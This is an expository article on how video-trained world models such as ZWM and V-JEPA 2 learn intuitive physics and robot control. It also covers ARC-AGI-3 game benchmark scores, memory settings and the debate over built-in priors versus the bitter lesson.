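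These results are compatible because the tests are so different. Aw's test didn't cover hidden objects, which would require memory of more than one frame. It was also fairly lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than to the starting picture.

Still, there is good evidence that ZWM's design helped. V-JEPA 2 did much worse than ZWM on the physics test when Aw and colleagues trained it on the same children's video, although the standard V-JEPA 2 was nearly perfect. ZWM itself did much worse when training hid equal shares of both frames. ZWM predicts pixels, so predicting abstract features can't be essential for learning this kind of physics.

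Some of ZWM came from its designers rather than from the children's video. They chose the network, the masks and the short gap between frames, and they wrote the programs that query the model. The program for finding objects assumes that parts which move together belong together, which is the cohesion part of the object prior. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism" and suggest that evolution might supply compact programs like these, while experience supplies the content.

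### Adding actions after watching

A film of a robot arm moving a cup shows how the arm and the cup move, but not which commands produced the movement, how heavy the cup is or how hard the gripper is squeezing. *Time-JEPA* (2026) adds physical measurements recorded over time to video training. More training on video alone raised accuracy on object permanence in GRASP from 57 to 66 per cent, and adding the measurements raised it to 70.

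Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, added actions in a second stage of training. They froze the encoder that had learned from internet video and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. At four frames per second, that is fewer than 900,000 transitions. Each action is seven numbers: how far the gripper moved in three directions, how it turned about three axes and how much it opened or closed. The predictor is a forward model that takes the features of the frames so far, the gripper's position and the action, and predicts the features of the next frame. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels.

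The robot receives a picture of the goal. The system tries many possible actions in the forward model and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture. The robot carries out that action, takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which had learned to imitate more than a million robot recordings and then trained on the full set from which the 62 hours came. Each figure comes from 20 trials:

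| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

An action-conditioned version of Cosmos, tested in one laboratory, never completed the pick-and-place tasks. It also took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

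These results are impressive for so little robot data, and they suggest that watching replaced a lot of acting. They don't show how much, because V-JEPA 2-AC plans with a forward model while Octo imitates, and planning may account for part of the difference. The pick-and-place tasks were also made easier by giving the robot pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so it never had to work out that it should grasp the cup before moving it. Longer plans are harder because small prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

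The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, which determines whether a movement of the gripper appears as a shift to the left or towards the viewer. The system had to infer this from the picture, but the robot's base was often out of view, which left the direction ambiguous. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The encoder had learned a great deal from a million hours of video about how scenes change, but the link between command and sensation still depended on the particular setup.

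Newer models also add actions only after training on video. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained a world model called AVJ-WM on video with sound, then inserted small adapters that feed in the action. The adapters initially have no effect, so training with actions starts from what the model learned by watching. In simulated navigation, the model succeeded 40 per cent of the time when the goal was a picture of a place more than nine seconds away, and 19 per cent when the goal was a sound. The best competing models succeeded 27 and 5 per cent of the time.

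Hristov and colleagues checked whether three other recent models, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, use the actions they receive. When they reversed the action but kept the outcome the same, the prediction error rose in all three. But changing the colours in the scene also raised the error, even though the physics stayed the same. A change in lighting might therefore mislead a planner that compares predicted features with a goal picture. *InternW0* (2026) adds force measurements to vision, which can help a robot tell whether it has a secure grip.

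### Does watching remove the need for a prior?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. V-JEPA's results support a limited version of this claim. Without built-in object slots or a law of motion, the model learned some of what those priors would have supplied. But it learned little about solidity and collisions, and its successor often fails to predict an object that has been out of sight for half a second.

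The designers also made choices that favour some regularities over others. They chose which parts of the video to hide and decided that the features should keep what is predictable. They also selected the videos, which were filmed by people who had already pointed their cameras at things worth watching. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some such bias is unavoidable.

A robot that starts with V-JEPA 2 uses the learned features as a prior, and most of the cost of that prior is in pretraining. If 10,000 tasks share a million hours of video, each task's share is 100 hours, and an hour of existing video is far cheaper than an hour on a robot. Pretraining is therefore worthwhile for a company with many robots, but it does little to explain how a chick or an infant could learn so quickly.

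ZWM suggests that more structure in the design can greatly reduce the amount of video needed, at least for visible events. Contact may be harder to learn this way. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the videos, or that V-JEPA may need a more elaborate design to represent them. They also say an agent may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

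## What happens when large pretrained models meet unfamiliar controls?

V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, but it still needed recordings of a robot arm to learn what the arm's commands did. A large language model also learns a great deal about the world before it acts, mostly from text and pictures. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how quickly such a model can work out unfamiliar controls and rules. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent, but by November one had scored 100 per cent.

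### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64×64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The prompt for an AI model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains only how to reply. The model has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

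The games' designers allowed only mechanics that rest on what Spelke calls core knowledge. Objects persist, collide and hide one another, and some pursue goals. Players may need basic geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside, and simple physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go".

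The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. On later levels, a player acting at random should win less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation describes the games as fully solvable by humans because it kept only those that at least two people finished, out of about ten members of the public who tried each one. However, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that people completed only 42 per cent of their attempts at the 25 public games (145 of 342).

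### How the score works

The benchmark measures action efficiency, or how few actions an agent needs to complete an unfamiliar task. For each level,

score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. If h is 20, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 100 per cent, one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 4 per cent. The test stops the agent at 100 actions, five times the human median. An agent that takes fewer actions than the human median can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, but not on a whole game.

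Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the sixth has six times the weight of the first, so an agent that finishes only the first level can score at most 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Because of the squaring and the weights, an agent can learn something and still score very low. An agent that finished every level of every game, but took three times as many actions as people, would score only 11 per cent.

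The median person would not score 100 per cent either, because h excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

ARC Prize now uses two setups to test commercial models on 55 unpublished games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

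| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

At maximum reasoning effort and with its earlier reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score for each later model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores for comparison.

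ARC Prize also runs an open competition in which agents must run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't use the largest commercial models. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs, a small research company, won in December 2026 with 72.56 per cent, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry's language model tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Nobody trains the model on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in those files and in the text it is reading.

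### What the early models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 records of play from the spring of 2026. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined these two sensorimotor contingencies, and it scored zero.

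The models' earlier training also misled them. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others, then spent their moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout. A prior from training can thus be far too specific. Expecting things to bounce is useful in many more games than expecting a paddle and a wall of bricks.

Winning a level didn't always correct a mistake. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the second required the player to push shapes into matching places, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

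### Why memory mattered so much

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, OpenAI's researchers looked at how the test handled the model's memory. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of 64×64 squares takes 4,096 characters at one character per square, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game. A model playing that level would already have lost the record of its first moves, which may have shown what the keys do.

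OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings in its official scores so that comparisons are fair. Since September it has published scores both with and without such settings.

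The standard setup gives every model the same conditions, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. Yamin and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent needs memory to tell apart games that look the same but respond differently. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the standard setup and 96.7 per cent when its earlier state was preserved.

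Memory doesn't account for all of the progress. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the private games, which are harder.

### Notes about objects and rules

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it represented the games. ARC Prize describes them as a compact shorthand that the model made up as it played. In a game with extending bars of different colours, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so the note is a plan to change two bars' lengths in a particular order.

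Another note from the same game, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", is a table of sensorimotor contingencies that lists what each control does and where to click for it. In a different game, the model wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

These notes resemble the states of an object-centric model. They name separate things, list the properties that change and leave out the background, although OpenAI's model received only a grid of colours. The model therefore did roughly what EMPA's designers had done by hand when they gave EMPA a list of objects. But the notes are only part of the model's memory. In the setup where it scored 99.9 per cent, it also carried over reasoning from move to move, which ARC Prize could not see.

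In a third setup, the model could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for guards on patrol. A fourth program compared the model's predictions with what the model saw. Together, the programs were in effect a forward model of the game and a way to check it. ARC Prize points out that these results are not directly comparable with people's, because the human testers had no code or scratch paper.

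### What the scores show about priors

These results are good evidence that an agent can use assumptions it acquired in training to act as efficiently as people. The best language models complete unfamiliar levels in about as many actions as people, or fewer. By contrast, AXIOM needed thousands of steps per game, even with the objects and simple motions its designers had to build in.

It is harder to tell how general those assumptions are. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer can generate millions of puzzles similar to a benchmark and train a model on them. It gives some evidence from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark that represents colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this kind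 of preparation less useful, but we can't tell from a score how much of it took place.

The designers also limited the games to core knowledge, so the games never violate the object prior and can't show how quickly a model would stop relying on it.

The games are also easier than most physical tasks because nothing changes while the player thinks, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One press is therefore enough to learn what a key does in a given situation. If a key worked only 80 per cent of the time, an agent would need 64 presses to measure that rate with a typical error of five percentage points. Even if each action worked 99 per cent of the time, a plan of 100 actions would go entirely right only 37 per cent of the time.

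The score counts an agent's actions but not how much it thinks. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Counting only actions is a reasonable way to measure how much experience an agent needs, but an agent doesn't have several minutes to think when a cup is falling.

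### Do hand-made tools help?

Competitors have tried to help models by building in knowledge of how to play. In 2025 Tufa Labs won a preview competition with a score of 12.58 per cent. Its agent used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and favoured those. According to the podcast MLST, which interviewed the team, this approach failed once the organisers scored action efficiency and added unseen games. Many actions change the picture without bringing the player closer to winning.

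The company's next agent, The Duck, won a milestone prize in June 2026. It is a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs said that hand-crafted tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised. Similarly, the third-placed team had its best run with all the extra machinery it had built turned off.

This evidence is fairly weak. ARC Prize reported the remark without figures, and The Duck still had a ready-made tool for dividing the board into regions. The second-placed agent used several hard-coded rules. For example, it preferred to click on small shapes in rare colours, which look like buttons, and it stopped clicking on a type of object that never responded.

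Other results suggest that tools help when they suit the game. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero alone and 97.1 per cent with software from Duke University that let it search its own history with code. In another game it scored zero either way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models divide each picture into objects and variables, write the game's rules as a program, and test the program against what had happened. Their system scored about 99 per cent on the public games in July 2026, using models that scored poorly in the standard setup. However, it replayed low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

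Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did as well on the harder private games without that procedure. Its notes suggest that it was already dividing the picture and inferring rules by itself. If so, instructions to do this would have helped little.

### Controlling a humanoid robot

Language models have much more trouble controlling a body. In robotics tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a model's performance depended heavily on how the researchers connected it to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Anthropic concluded that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid without such a controller. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced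 a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks.

In ARC-AGI-3, the player picks one key or one square per turn, with no time limit. A robot with 25 joints that takes new commands 50 times a second needs 1,250 numbers every second, and it falls over if they are wrong. The effect of each number also depends on the robot's posture, its speed and what its feet are touching. A language model may have learned from text that a cup will fall if the hand lets go, but people have written very little about how much ankle torque it takes to stay upright. The supervised controller supplies the sensorimotor contingencies that the language model lacks.

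### The bitter lesson and the price of data

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps for a while, but a more general method, based on search or learning, overtakes it as computing gets cheaper. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On MLST, Benjamin Crouzier, the founder of Tufa Labs, applied the lesson to hand-built tools for language models.

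The history of ARC's benchmarks fits this pattern. In 2020, the winning program on the first benchmark solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, neural networks that kept training during the test had reached 53.5 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, elaborate tools helped weaker models for a few months, until better models needed few tools besides a memory.

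One reply is that pretraining data is itself a prior, and a very large one. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 114,000 years to read the 10 trillion words a model might train on. The people who wrote those words already saw the world as objects. The sentence "the cup rolled off the table and broke" divides a scene into things and describes how they moved, so a network that learns from it gets the results of human perception without having to discover objects in raw sensations. On this view, researchers still build in human knowledge, but they supply it as training data instead of rules.

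*ARC-AGI-3* makes the related argument that current models' reasoning depends on how well their training covered a subject and on whether someone can check the answers exactly, and that supplying both is expensive. The results since March 2026 count against a strict version of this claim, unless developers trained their models on many similar games.

Sutton objected to researchers designing priors by hand and never said that a learner could do without them, so the reply does not refute his argument. The amount of pretraining also matters less when many tasks share it, as with V-JEPA 2. If a billion tasks shared those 114,000 years of reading, each task's share would be about 40 minutes, not much longer than the 30 minutes ARC Prize allowed a person for one game.

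But this only works if the data exists. The internet contains trillions of words about objects but hardly any records of the commands sent to a particular robot's joints and what its sensors then measured. Engineers therefore often train walking controllers in simulators, where a robot can fall over millions of times without breaking. The people who wrote those simulators programmed in solid objects and Newton's laws.
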